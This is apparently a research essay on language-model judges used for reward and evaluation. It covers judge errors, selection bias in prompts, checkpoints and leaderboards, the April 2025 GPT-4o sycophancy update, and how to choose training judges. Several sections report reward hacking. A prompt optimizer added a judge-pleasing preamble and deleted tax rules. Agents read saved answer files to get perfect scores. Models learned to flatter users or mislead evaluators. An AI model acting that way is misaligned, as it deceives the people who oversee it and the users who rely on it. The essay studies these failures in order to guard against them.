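These judges could have solved most of the problems themselves. Qwen3-4B gets 93 percent of them right when it can work through them before answering. Telling it to recompute the answer before scoring and to reject when unsure didn't help much, since it still passed 71.9 percent of the wrong answers in the 128-problem subset.

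Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, and to pass the candidate only if the two match. The judge can see the candidate answer throughout. With this rule, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from 71.9 to 1.2 percent.

The rule works because a judge that solves the problem independently can pass a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-pass rate is then at most its own error rate on those problems, which is 1 − 0.93 = 0.07. The rate is usually much lower, since two wrong solvers seldom reach the same number. Under the earlier instruction the rate was 71.9 percent, about ten times this limit, so that judge's "own" solution must have depended heavily on the candidate's answer.

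*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference answer as one that silently solves the task again and compares results. Zhou's experiment suggests that judges often skip this step unless the procedure forces it. But the order of the steps may not explain the whole improvement. The scoring judge had at most 256 tokens for its verdict, and this model's accuracy depends heavily on how much it can reason, so some of the gain may have come from having more tokens to reason with. The rule also has the judge check whether answers match instead of assessing their quality.

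A stricter version hid the candidate answer until the judge had given its own. When used as the reward, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the false gain, but accuracy stayed flat.

Having the judge write its own solution first requires a judge that can do the task. On 120 programming problems, Zhou had each judge pick from 16 candidate programs, then compared how often the judge passed its picks with how often those picks passed hidden tests. Writing a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Comparing a candidate with the judge's own solution also requires a task where answers either match or don't, unlike replying to a worried patient, where two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common.

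### A training judge that stayed reliable

Using one judge for both training and testing isn't always misleading. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory. Qwen2.5-72B supplied the reward and graded the test, but it was given the reference answer each time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama's accuracy as graded by this judge rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent, and the other two models gained 13 to 14 points.

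To check for exploitation, the team had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge used in training agreed with people on 89 percent of the earlier answers and 95 percent of the later ones. Five other judges, which had not supplied rewards, graded the same answers. Agreement with people rose for three, stayed the same for one and fell by two points for one. None of the six judges passed an answer that people had rejected.

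The sample is small, with only 36 wrong answers among the later ones, so finding no false passes is compatible with a true false-pass rate of up to 8 percent. At that rate, false passes would account for at most 5 of Llama's 16 points, and most of the gain would still be real. The judge disagreed with people only by failing right answers, and these errors fell from 11 of 56 right answers to 5 of 64. If that drop isn't chance, the policy had partly learned to phrase its answers so that the judge could recognize them as right, which doesn't harm the user.

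The difference from Zhou's experiment is that the judge has a reference answer. A judge that compares "Lyon" with the reference answer "Paris" doesn't need to weigh a plausible argument for Lyon. This protection depends on how well the judge makes the comparison. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o with reference answers for both the reward and one of its tests, and warns that weaker judges may accept wrong answers that are excessively long.

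Persuasive wording can't change the result of an exact string match, but exact matching did much worse as a reward in the experiments of Yang and colleagues. It raised Llama's accuracy by only 2 points instead of 16, because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly and left the policy with too few rewards to learn from. A developer can reasonably train on a reference-based judge and reserve exact matching, or a sample of human grades, for checking the result.

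### What makes a measurement independent

A measurement is independent of training if its errors did not influence the outputs it grades. Such a measurement can still be wrong, but a policy that never trained against it has had no chance to learn its weaknesses. For example, an exact-match test can reject correct answers with unusual wording, so if training teaches a policy to answer in full sentences, its score may fall even though its answers have improved.

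Human graders are the usual alternative when there is no answer key. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for language-model judges, describes researchers who trained a model on another model's feedback and then had people measure its win rate and harmlessness. But people share some of the model judges' weaknesses. Zhou cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators. Human grades are most useful when the graders can check an answer rather than go by how it reads.

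A second judge is independent only if its errors differ from the training judge's, and retraining the same model doesn't make them different enough. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, two judges trained from Qwen that differed only in random seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Changing the judging procedure can matter more than changing the judge model. In Zhou's experiment, Llama accepted 57 percent of the trained policy's wrong answers, while Qwen3-4B itself accepted 1 percent when it had to solve each problem without seeing the candidate answer.

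A judge used for measurement must also play no part in selection. In Zhou's programming test, which involved no training, the smallest judge overestimated the pass rate by 20 percentage points for random programs and by 59 points for the programs it picked from sets of 16. Its picks passed the hidden tests 29 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for random programs. Selecting by the judge's score favored programs the judge had overrated, much as training does. A developer who repeatedly uses one evaluation to decide which version to keep applies the same pressure more slowly.

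## Developers who choose prompts, checkpoints and releases by a score

A developer who writes 20 prompts, has a judge score the answers each one produces and keeps the highest-scoring one is optimizing against the judge, even without a gradient. This is best-of-20 selection applied to prompts instead of responses. Using scores to choose a checkpoint from a training run or a product version to release works the same way. The judge's errors then partly determine what reaches the user, although developers usually think of these steps as evaluation.

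### How much of the winner's lead is real

A candidate's measured score is the sum of its true quality, the judge's bias for or against it, and luck, meaning whatever would change if the developer reran the test on new cases. Suppose quality and bias each have a standard deviation of 2 points across candidates, and luck has a standard deviation of 4 points, which is about the sampling error of an 80 percent pass rate on 100 cases.

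The highest of several independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.2 for 5 draws, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. Here the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2² + 4²) = 4.9 points, so the highest-scoring of 20 candidates is on average about 9.1 points above the mean. This lead divides in proportion to the variances, so one sixth of it comes from quality, one sixth from bias and two thirds from luck.

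| Measurement of the winner | Lead over the average candidate |
|---|---|
| The test that chose it | 9.1 points |
| New cases, same judge | 3.0 points |
| True quality | 1.5 points |

Retesting the winner on new cases removes the luck from its score, because luck on the new cases averages zero, but it doesn't remove the judge's bias. If the judge scores the winner's wording too highly, it will do so on the new cases too, and a retest on a million cases would still show a lead of 3 points. Half of that lead comes from the bias. The developer has still made a good choice, since the winner is better than the average candidate.

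### Rounds that start from the last winner

Most automated searches pick the best candidate, generate variations on it, keep the best of those and repeat. Picking the best of 100 candidates once gains 2.5 standard deviations on average. Ten rounds of ten candidates also take 100 evaluations, but they gain about 15 standard deviations, or 1.5 per round, if each round's variations spread around the last winner by one standard deviation. A single pick would need more than 10⁵⁰ candidates to gain that much.

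Real searches gain much less than this, because small edits vary less than new prompts and good edits run out. Edits that improve quality may run out well before edits that raise the judge's score, as in the earlier example with a ceiling on quality. Reusing the same test cases makes this worse, because an edit that happens to suit those cases stays in the prompt and later rounds build on it.

An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, argues that choosing among finished models is still much safer than training against the same test. In its example, 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model (one that behaves as intended). A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. Out of 100 ideas, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a developer who tries ideas at random until one passes gets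 an aligned model half the time. Suppose the developer instead trains with a penalty for failing the test, and a small change would make any failing misaligned model pass. Training probably makes that change, so the chance of an aligned model stays at 10 percent.

The 50 percent figure depends on developers drawing each idea at random and stopping at the first one that passes. The post acknowledges that developers instead use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually want the highest score they can get. Both habits make selection more like training.

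### A prompt optimizer that learned the judge's vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such a search on commercial systems for contract review, legal compliance and code quality. In each round, one model diagnoses the cases an agent failed and another drafts an edit to the agent's prompt. A third model, the auditor, reviews the edit. A coordinating agent then reruns the tests and keeps the edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

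In the compliance tests, a judge checked whether the agent's reasons for flagging a clause matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer wrapped every explanation in a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. The exact size of the jump is doubtful because the two rates can't be out of the same number of cases. None of the compliance suites that Wahi lists has more than 19 cases, so 23.1 percent has to mean 3 of 13, and no whole number of passes out of 13 gives 80.0 percent.

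Label errors had similar effects. A data-loading bug had marked a contract as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses, so the agent appeared to be wrong when it flagged the omission. The optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt, and the score went up.

Wahi also used the method to improve a judge, rewriting its instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to those of senior engineers. The judge's ratings exactly matched the engineers' on 12 of the 15 directories used for tuning (80 percent). With the same prompt, they matched on 28 of the full set of 54 (51.9 percent). If the 12 earlier matches held, the judge matched the engineers on only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41 percent.

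Choosing among prompts can produce a gap like this through luck alone. A judge prompt that agrees with the labels 52 percent of the time will match them on at least 12 of 15 directories, or 80 percent, about once in 40 tries. If 20 such prompts made independent errors, the best would score at least that high about 40 percent of the time. Part of the gap may also come from the labels, because those for the other 39 directories came from a model calibrated on the engineers' ratings.

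The 51.9 percent is itself the best result from six rounds on the same 54 directories. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not improve on the starting 46.3 percent. The last round, which made the judge write its reasons before its rating, matched three more directories than the original prompt. Wahi treats this as evidence that constraints on a judge's output work better than advice. A gain of three directories could easily be luck, although the average error also fell, from 0.67 to 0.57 on a five-point scale.

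### What the fixed checks caught

To fix this, Wahi lets ordinary program checks overrule the auditor. A program rejects any edit that adds more than one example, normally rejects more than two changes to the instructions, and blocks edits that tell the agent to read files or run commands. It also checks that the edited prompt still has a valid format. If an edit passes these checks and the auditor's review but lowers the pass rate, the system restores the old prompt. In about 50 rounds, Wahi logged 13 rejections and reversals.

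| Reason | Count |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed an impossible case | 1 |

The auditor had approved all six edits that lowered the pass rate, including one that cut it from 88.9 to 33.3 percent. The placeholder came from an early version of the judge-tuning loop. Without its rubric, the judge returned text that the scoring program couldn't read, and the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the broken prompt beat the original. Wahi reports that a person caught this one, although the log lists it among the automatic rejections.

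One contract test accidentally required the agent to flag a single punctuation mark as a serious violation, which no agent analyzing honestly would do. When agents scored 47 out of 47, Wahi found that they had been reading saved answer files. Without those files, they scored 68.1 percent. Wahi now includes an impossible case on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

None of the 13 entries is for favored vocabulary. The limits on edits slow drift toward such vocabulary, but a short preamble stays within those limits and raises the pass rate. Held-out cases wouldn't expose the drift either if the same judge grades them, because the preamble raises scores there too. Detecting it requires a measure that ignores the wording of the reasons, such as the agent's precision at finding defects.

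### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The same arithmetic applies on Chatbot Arena, where people do the judging. The site lets developers test unreleased models under false names. A developer could test many variants and publish only the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for vision models. They counted 10 from Google.

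Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they tested the effect with its models. They entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different late-stage versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still gains from luck. The intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11. If a developer tested 27 identical copies with the same precision, the highest score would be about 21 points too high on average.

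The two sides give very different figures for the advantage, but dividing each figure by the expected maximum for its number of variants shows that the sides differ only in the spread they assume.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, section summary | 10 | 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | 50 | 27 |
| Arena, with 3,000 votes | 50 | 11 | 5 |

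Arena objects that the large figures come from a simulation with an arbitrary spread, and the two figures in the paper don't agree. Arena's own figure measures only the effect of luck, which disappears as new votes arrive after release. Real variants also differ in how much voters like them. The 38-point gap between Cohere's two versions is a little over two standard errors, so it was probably not all luck.

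According to The Decoder, the leaderboard's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models fit the preferences of millions of people. Whether this is a benefit depends on what voters reward. If they like a style more than it deserves, new votes from the same kind of voter will confirm the mistake. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. The operators' statement, quoted by Willison (2025), says Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized for human preference. The operators then added the publicly downloadable version separately.

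Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues found that a small model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5 percent when trained without Arena data to 49.9 percent when trained on a mix with 70 percent Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9. Arena points out that a language model judges Arena-Hard, so the higher win rate doesn't measure a gain with human voters.

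Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. A released model's score now counts as preliminary until enough new votes have come in, which reduces the effect of luck but not of the voters' biases.

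### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. They studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses answer keys instead of votes or judges. The top model led the next by 2.61 standard errors. If the two were equally good and the developer tried only one variant, luck would produce a lead that large 0.45 percent of the time. If the developer tried 27, the chance could be as high as 27 × 0.45 ≈ 12 percent, well above the usual 5 percent limit.

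This is a worst case, because variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong and give luck fewer separate chances. In the scenarios that Yang and Chen consider, 27 variants raise the required lead as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. On their assumptions, the top model's lead would survive up to 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not 27. Another lead, of 3.01 standard errors on a later version of the leaderboard, passed every version of the test. (The 27 comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and nobody knows the number for this leaderboard.)

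Of 394 leads between adjacent models in the ranking, 391 were too small to be statistically significant even if each developer had tried only one model. The calculation assumes that the developer fixed the list of candidates in advance, so it doesn't cover a search that uses each score to design the next candidate, as Wahi's optimizer does.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version passed the company's checks.

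OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't report an experiment that separated the changes, so how much each contributed is unknown. Its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

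Before release, the model did well on offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test with a small group of users. No evaluation that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The Decoder reports that the candidate, known internally as HH, became the favorite in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behavior reportedly found it too sycophantic and advised against release. OpenAI, however, says sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. In both accounts, positive user metrics outweighed the testers' doubts.

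The A/B test was not independent of training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it takes from such tests, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the reward. If users give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, training makes the model more agreeable, and the test then shows that users like it. A larger A/B test would have measured the same preference more precisely. Of the checks described, only the expert testers had noticed something wrong, and they had no power to stop the release.

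Since then, OpenAI has said it will test for sycophancy before each release and let behavior problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good.

### How large the inflation has been

Selection seems to inflate scores only a little when answers are graded against a key and the search is modest. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using random search or DSPy, an automatic prompt optimizer. The best prompt's score on the questions used to select it was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average, and 5.2 points above in the worst group of runs.

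That overstates the inflation, because the reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and the best prompt really is better than average. A fairer comparison is to pick the prompt on one half of the questions, score it on the other half, and average the results over ten random splits. The winner's original score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average in each of the four combinations of subject and search method. Some of that difference comes from choosing with half as many questions, so luck probably accounts for less than a point.

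Wahi reports little overfitting in one example of prompt optimization with a language-model judge. On the largest suite, one round of prompt improvement raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the optimizer and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is only two cases, which is weak evidence. The judging method was also the same for both sets, so the comparison does not test for judge bias.

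The much larger failures in these cases, such as the preamble of favored terms and the flattering GPT-4o, came from systematic bias in the scoring. I think developers with reasonably large test sets should therefore worry more about bias than luck, although nobody has measured both in the same search.

### Defenses and their costs

New test cases remove luck, but precise measurement needs many of them. To know a pass rate near 80 percent to within 2 points either way takes about 1,500 cases, and Wahi's largest suite had 100. Running that suite used about 45 million tokens, while diagnosing failures, writing an edit and reviewing it used about 15,000. At the same cost per case, one precise measurement would take nearly 700 million tokens. (Comparing two prompts on the same cases usually needs fewer.)

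Limiting how often developers check the score reduces the effects of luck and bias, but it reduces the real gain by the same proportion. With 3 candidates instead of 20, the winner in the opening example would appear 4.1 points better than average instead of 9.1, and its true advantage would fall from 1.5 points to 0.7. Developers can instead keep all their candidates and require a larger lead. For 27 tries, the simplest correction raises the required lead from 1.64 to 2.90 standard errors. Reaching that lead with the same real improvement takes about three times as many test cases. Limiting checks matters most in a search with many rounds, where each round adds to the errors of the one before.

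Developers can also protect against bias by keeping a final measure that they never use to choose prompts, checkpoints or releases, provided its errors differ from the judge's. However, they then can't use that measure to improve the model. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the Alignment Forum post, makes this trade-off explicit. Some measures are more useful in training, while others are more useful if held back for evaluation, and the measures a developer holds back determine how well they can evaluate the trained model.

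A measure kept in reserve also has to be able to stop a release, or it serves no purpose. Each time it stops one and the developer tries again, the measure becomes a little less independent. Its independence falls least when the developer starts again with an unrelated idea, as in the example where half of the models that pass are aligned. Reading the failed cases and repairing the model until they pass reduces it most, because those cases have then become part of the search. Wahi's coordinating agent limits this by reading only the pass rate on held-out cases, not the failed cases themselves.

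## Choosing a judge for training

A developer choosing a judge for training often knows little about each candidate beyond its benchmark accuracy. Two hypothetical judges, built from the additive model, show why the more accurate judge can be better for evaluation but worse for training.

### A biased judge and a noisy one

In the earlier worked example, true quality is q − 0.05z and Judge A's score is q + 0.25z, where z is a feature the policy can produce at will. Judge A picks the better of two random responses 91 percent of the time.

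Judge B has no bias. Its score is true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7, drawn independently for each call. The same geometry as before gives an error rate of arctan(0.7)/180° = 35.0/180, or 19 percent, on random pairs, so its accuracy is 81 percent.

A is better for picking the best of 16 ordinary responses. The highest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the gain in quality is that figure times the correlation between score and quality, which is 0.96 for A and 0.82 for B. B would need about 31 samples to match A's gain from 16.

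Under training that can move the feature freely, B is better.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs ranked correctly | 91% | 81% |
| Quality gained by best-of-16 | 1.69 | 1.45 |
| True quality after training at β = 9 | 1.51 | 1.64 |
| True quality after training at β = 80 | 0.72 | 1.92 |

(The last two rows use the version of the example with a ceiling on q, and assume a run long enough for B's noise to average out.)

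Best-of-16 uses each score once, so the noise in that score fully affects the selection. Training combines many scores, which averages out B's noise but leaves A's bonus in place.

B's noise still makes training less efficient. Among one policy's responses to a single prompt, q might have a standard deviation of only 0.3. Noise then makes up most of the variation in B's scores, and a run needs roughly six times as many samples as it would with a noiseless judge to estimate the direction of improvement equally well. B ranks only 63 percent of pairs of these responses correctly. If z varies as much as before, A ranks 73 percent correctly, so even an accuracy test on the policy's own responses would favor A.

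A developer can halve B's noise by averaging four calls, which raises B's accuracy to 89 percent and its best-of-16 gain to 1.67, almost level with A. Averaging four calls to A changes nothing, because A gives the same bonus each time.

B's advantage depends on two assumptions. The first is the ceiling, without which the ideal policy trained on A would do nearly as well. The second is that the policy can't learn to predict B's errors, but many real judges repeat the same error whenever they see the same response, so a policy could learn to predict it.

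### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, analyze a judge of B's type, with independent normal noise. If quality has standard deviation σ_r and the noise has standard deviation σ, a response that scores one point above average is really better by

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

points on average. For B this is 0.67. Accuracy depends on the same ratio of σ to σ_r, so for judges of this type it determines how much of a high score is real.

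To test whether learned judges behave this way, they trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used each reward model in turn as the gold judge and the other nine as training judges, which made 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing against the training judge by the gain from optimizing against the gold judge itself.

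Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this ratio for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but judges of similar accuracy still gave different results. With one gold judge, the gold score hardly fell as optimization increased. With another, it fell for nearly every training judge, which independent noise can't explain. The ten judges differed mainly in the number of random label errors in their training data, so this experiment probably understates how misleading accuracy can be when judges have different biases.

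The judge's accuracy on test pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted the outcome of best-of-n, while for PPO the best predictor was its accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling response. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further, so the judge's ability to rank good responses matters more.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found a larger difference between the two uses. In its benchmark, a judge usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. The researchers also used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from one policy on seven tasks. Benchmark scores correlated with results on these tasks at 0.87.

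When the same policy was trained with PPO against each of 17 reward models, low benchmark scores identified the worst reward models. But the reasonably good ones that matched the training set-up, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced about equally good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model had a different parent model from the policy or had learned from a different kind of prompt. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy.

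Even a small mismatch mattered. The policy was Tulu 3 and the mismatched reward models started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, though both descend from the same Llama base model. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the reward model. Their results come from the best checkpoint of each configuration, so they don't show how much quality fell if a run continued too long.

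A more specialized benchmark didn't clearly do better. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two good answers suits a particular user. The paper ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy and by the performance of the policies they produced. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. Both were higher than for two earlier benchmarks, and the paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor. But a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

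### Why a perfectly accurate judge can teach slowly

A judge's accuracy depends only on which response in a pair it scores higher, not on the size of the gap. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the size of these gaps limits how fast a policy can learn. The paper measures them by reward variance, the variance of a judge's scores over the responses a policy gives to one prompt.

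The simplest case is a policy that gives response 1 with probability p and response 2 otherwise. If their scores are r₁ and r₂, then

slope of the average score in the log-odds of response 1 = p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂)

reward variance = p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₂)².

A judge that scores two responses 0.01 and 0 ranks them as well as one that scores them 1 and 0, but it gives a slope one hundredth as steep. For any policy that generates text token by token, the general theorem gives a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound grows as the reward variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies it by ten. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the judge's score. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are also small, so a slope that starts out flat can't quickly steepen.

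A second theorem compares two extreme judges. One ranks every pair correctly but gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, so learning can be arbitrarily slow. The other scores one good response far above the rest, which it ranks wrongly. With 1,000 possible responses, this second judge can be right on as few as 0.2 percent of pairs, yet the policy quickly learns the good response if it sometimes produced that response before training. This proof assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately and uses the exact gradient.

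Accuracy is still useful, since Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate judge is always optimal for best-of-n. A third theorem shows that the better of two judges can depend on the starting policy, because a judge may separate one policy's responses well but give nearly equal scores to another's.

The main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and used an existing reward model as the true reward. Five training judges learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and stored responses from other models. A sixth was the true reward with the gaps between its scores compressed and its ranking unchanged. The table includes the compressed judge, the true reward, and three of the five judges trained on mixtures.

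| Training judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned from stored responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the compressed judge than with less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, an imperfect judge even raised true quality more than the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on stored responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the compressed judge, which the team designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy normally hurts. An average of variance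 and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The early lead didn't always last. If training continued long enough on an imperfect judge, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall. Judges that did well on stored responses but poorly on the policy's own trained the policy badly and tended to lead to reward hacking. In another test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but true quality rose no more than with the others because that model was inaccurate.

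High variance in a judge's scores is not enough reason to choose it, because bias and noise also increase variance. Judge B's scores vary more than A's only because they are noisier. The effect of score compression also depends on the training method. The main experiment used RLOO. Under GRPO, uniform compression would cancel out unless the gaps between scores became so small that rounding or noise hid them.

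### Ties within a prompt

Rubric verifiers that mark each criterion true or false often round away differences between responses by giving them the same total. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. For example, if six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, or 54 percent. If all eight tie, the group provides no learning signal for GRPO.

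They replaced the true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 in eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. Ties became rarer in all eight. After training, a stronger model graded each policy on two test sets, and the policies trained on ratings scored higher in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the better of the two training judges, GPT-OSS-20B, they won seven of eight, although this judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in all four of its settings. (The accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a rating that is slightly off earns partial credit and a wrong verdict earns none.)

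Having the judge mark all the criteria in one call saved computation but usually led to more ties. In the worst case, the share of groups in which all eight responses tied rose from 3 to 34 percent, and the policy's score on the matching science test fell from 0.516 to 0.494.

Tie rates don't fully explain how well a policy trains, however. When GPT-OSS-20B judged one of the medical policies without writing reasons, 39 percent of groups were entirely tied, compared with 6 percent when it wrote its reasons first. The two policies still scored about the same on HealthBench, at 0.262 and 0.261. Most differences in these experiments were only 0.01 to 0.03, so the evidence that finer scores train better policies is suggestive but not strong.

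### Similar accuracy, different errors

Judges with the same overall score can make opposite mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on whether cited web pages supported the claims attached to them. The models judged a long report with 624 citations, many of which the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Only 18.4 percent of the claims had factual support.

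The judges' F1 scores, which combine how many supported claims a judge accepts with how many of its acceptances are right, ranged from 0.65 to 0.75 with overlapping confidence intervals. Two of the closest were GPT-5.4-mini at 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B at 0.649. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims rejected, of 115 | 21 | 54 |
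| Unsupported claims accepted, of 509 | 71 | 12 |
| Share of acceptances that are wrong | 43% | 16% |

If used for training, GPT-5.4-mini would reward many more bad citations, and a policy could learn to write the kinds it accepts. GPT-OSS-120B would give no reward for nearly half of the good ones. Leung and colleagues suggest that training with a stricter judge like this might lead a policy to hedge or cite less. They didn't train a policy, so the predicted effects of both judges are untested. The shares in the last row also depend on the high proportion of bad citations in the test.

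### The most accurate judge, or the least exploitable one

A developer could reasonably choose the most accurate judge available, because more accurate judges usually make fewer errors of every kind, including errors a policy can exploit, and nobody can list all of a judge's biases in advance. In the medical and science runs, a stronger verifier reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

Wang's experiments on school mathematics also support choosing an accurate judge. Within a model family, larger judges were fooled less. With the least accurate judge, a policy that had solved 33 percent of held-out problems solved only 9 percent after 150 training steps. With the most accurate judge, it stayed at 33 percent, so the judge prevented harm but did not improve the policy. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 points, while training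 on the answer key raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points.

A smaller judge can be more accurate than a larger one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using a simple classifier trained on GPT-4o's labels. On a fixed set of science answers, this judge had a macro-F1 of 0.835, compared with 0.609 for an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts. The policy trained with the small judge also had a higher rubric score, 0.643 compared with 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long with the large model.

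Lower accuracy may be worth accepting in a judge used for training, because accuracy gives every error the same weight and training doesn't. Two earlier findings support this: the judges at Meta and Yale had equal agreement but opposite outcomes, and frequent random errors in the arithmetic verifiers did less harm than one rare trigger word. In Wang's data, two judges of similar size (7 and 8 billion parameters) were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (83 and 84 percent), but one ended up accepting 85 percent of the wrong answers it had originally rejected, and the other 67 percent.

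A small gain in a judge's accuracy may make no visible difference to the policy trained on it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that ranked the policy's own answers better than another judge did. The policy trained on it finished 1.3 points ahead on a mathematics test, with an interval from 0.5 points behind to 3.1 ahead. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared three rubric judges, including a 32-billion-parameter model and Claude Sonnet, and found that training on them produced policies of similar quality. However, Sonnet rewarded longer responses, and more of the resulting policy's outputs reached the length limit.

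A much more accurate judge is worth paying more for, since a poor judge is usually exploitable as well. When judges are within a few points of each other in accuracy, the kind of error they make is a better basis for choosing. No experiment has yet trained policies against two judges that differ only in accuracy and bias, so it is unknown how large an accuracy gap should outweigh a difference in bias.

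### Five checks before training

Experiments support some of the following checks better than others.

| Check | What experiments support | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | In verifier audits, systematic overpayment did more damage than random error | That an audit will find the features a new policy would exploit |
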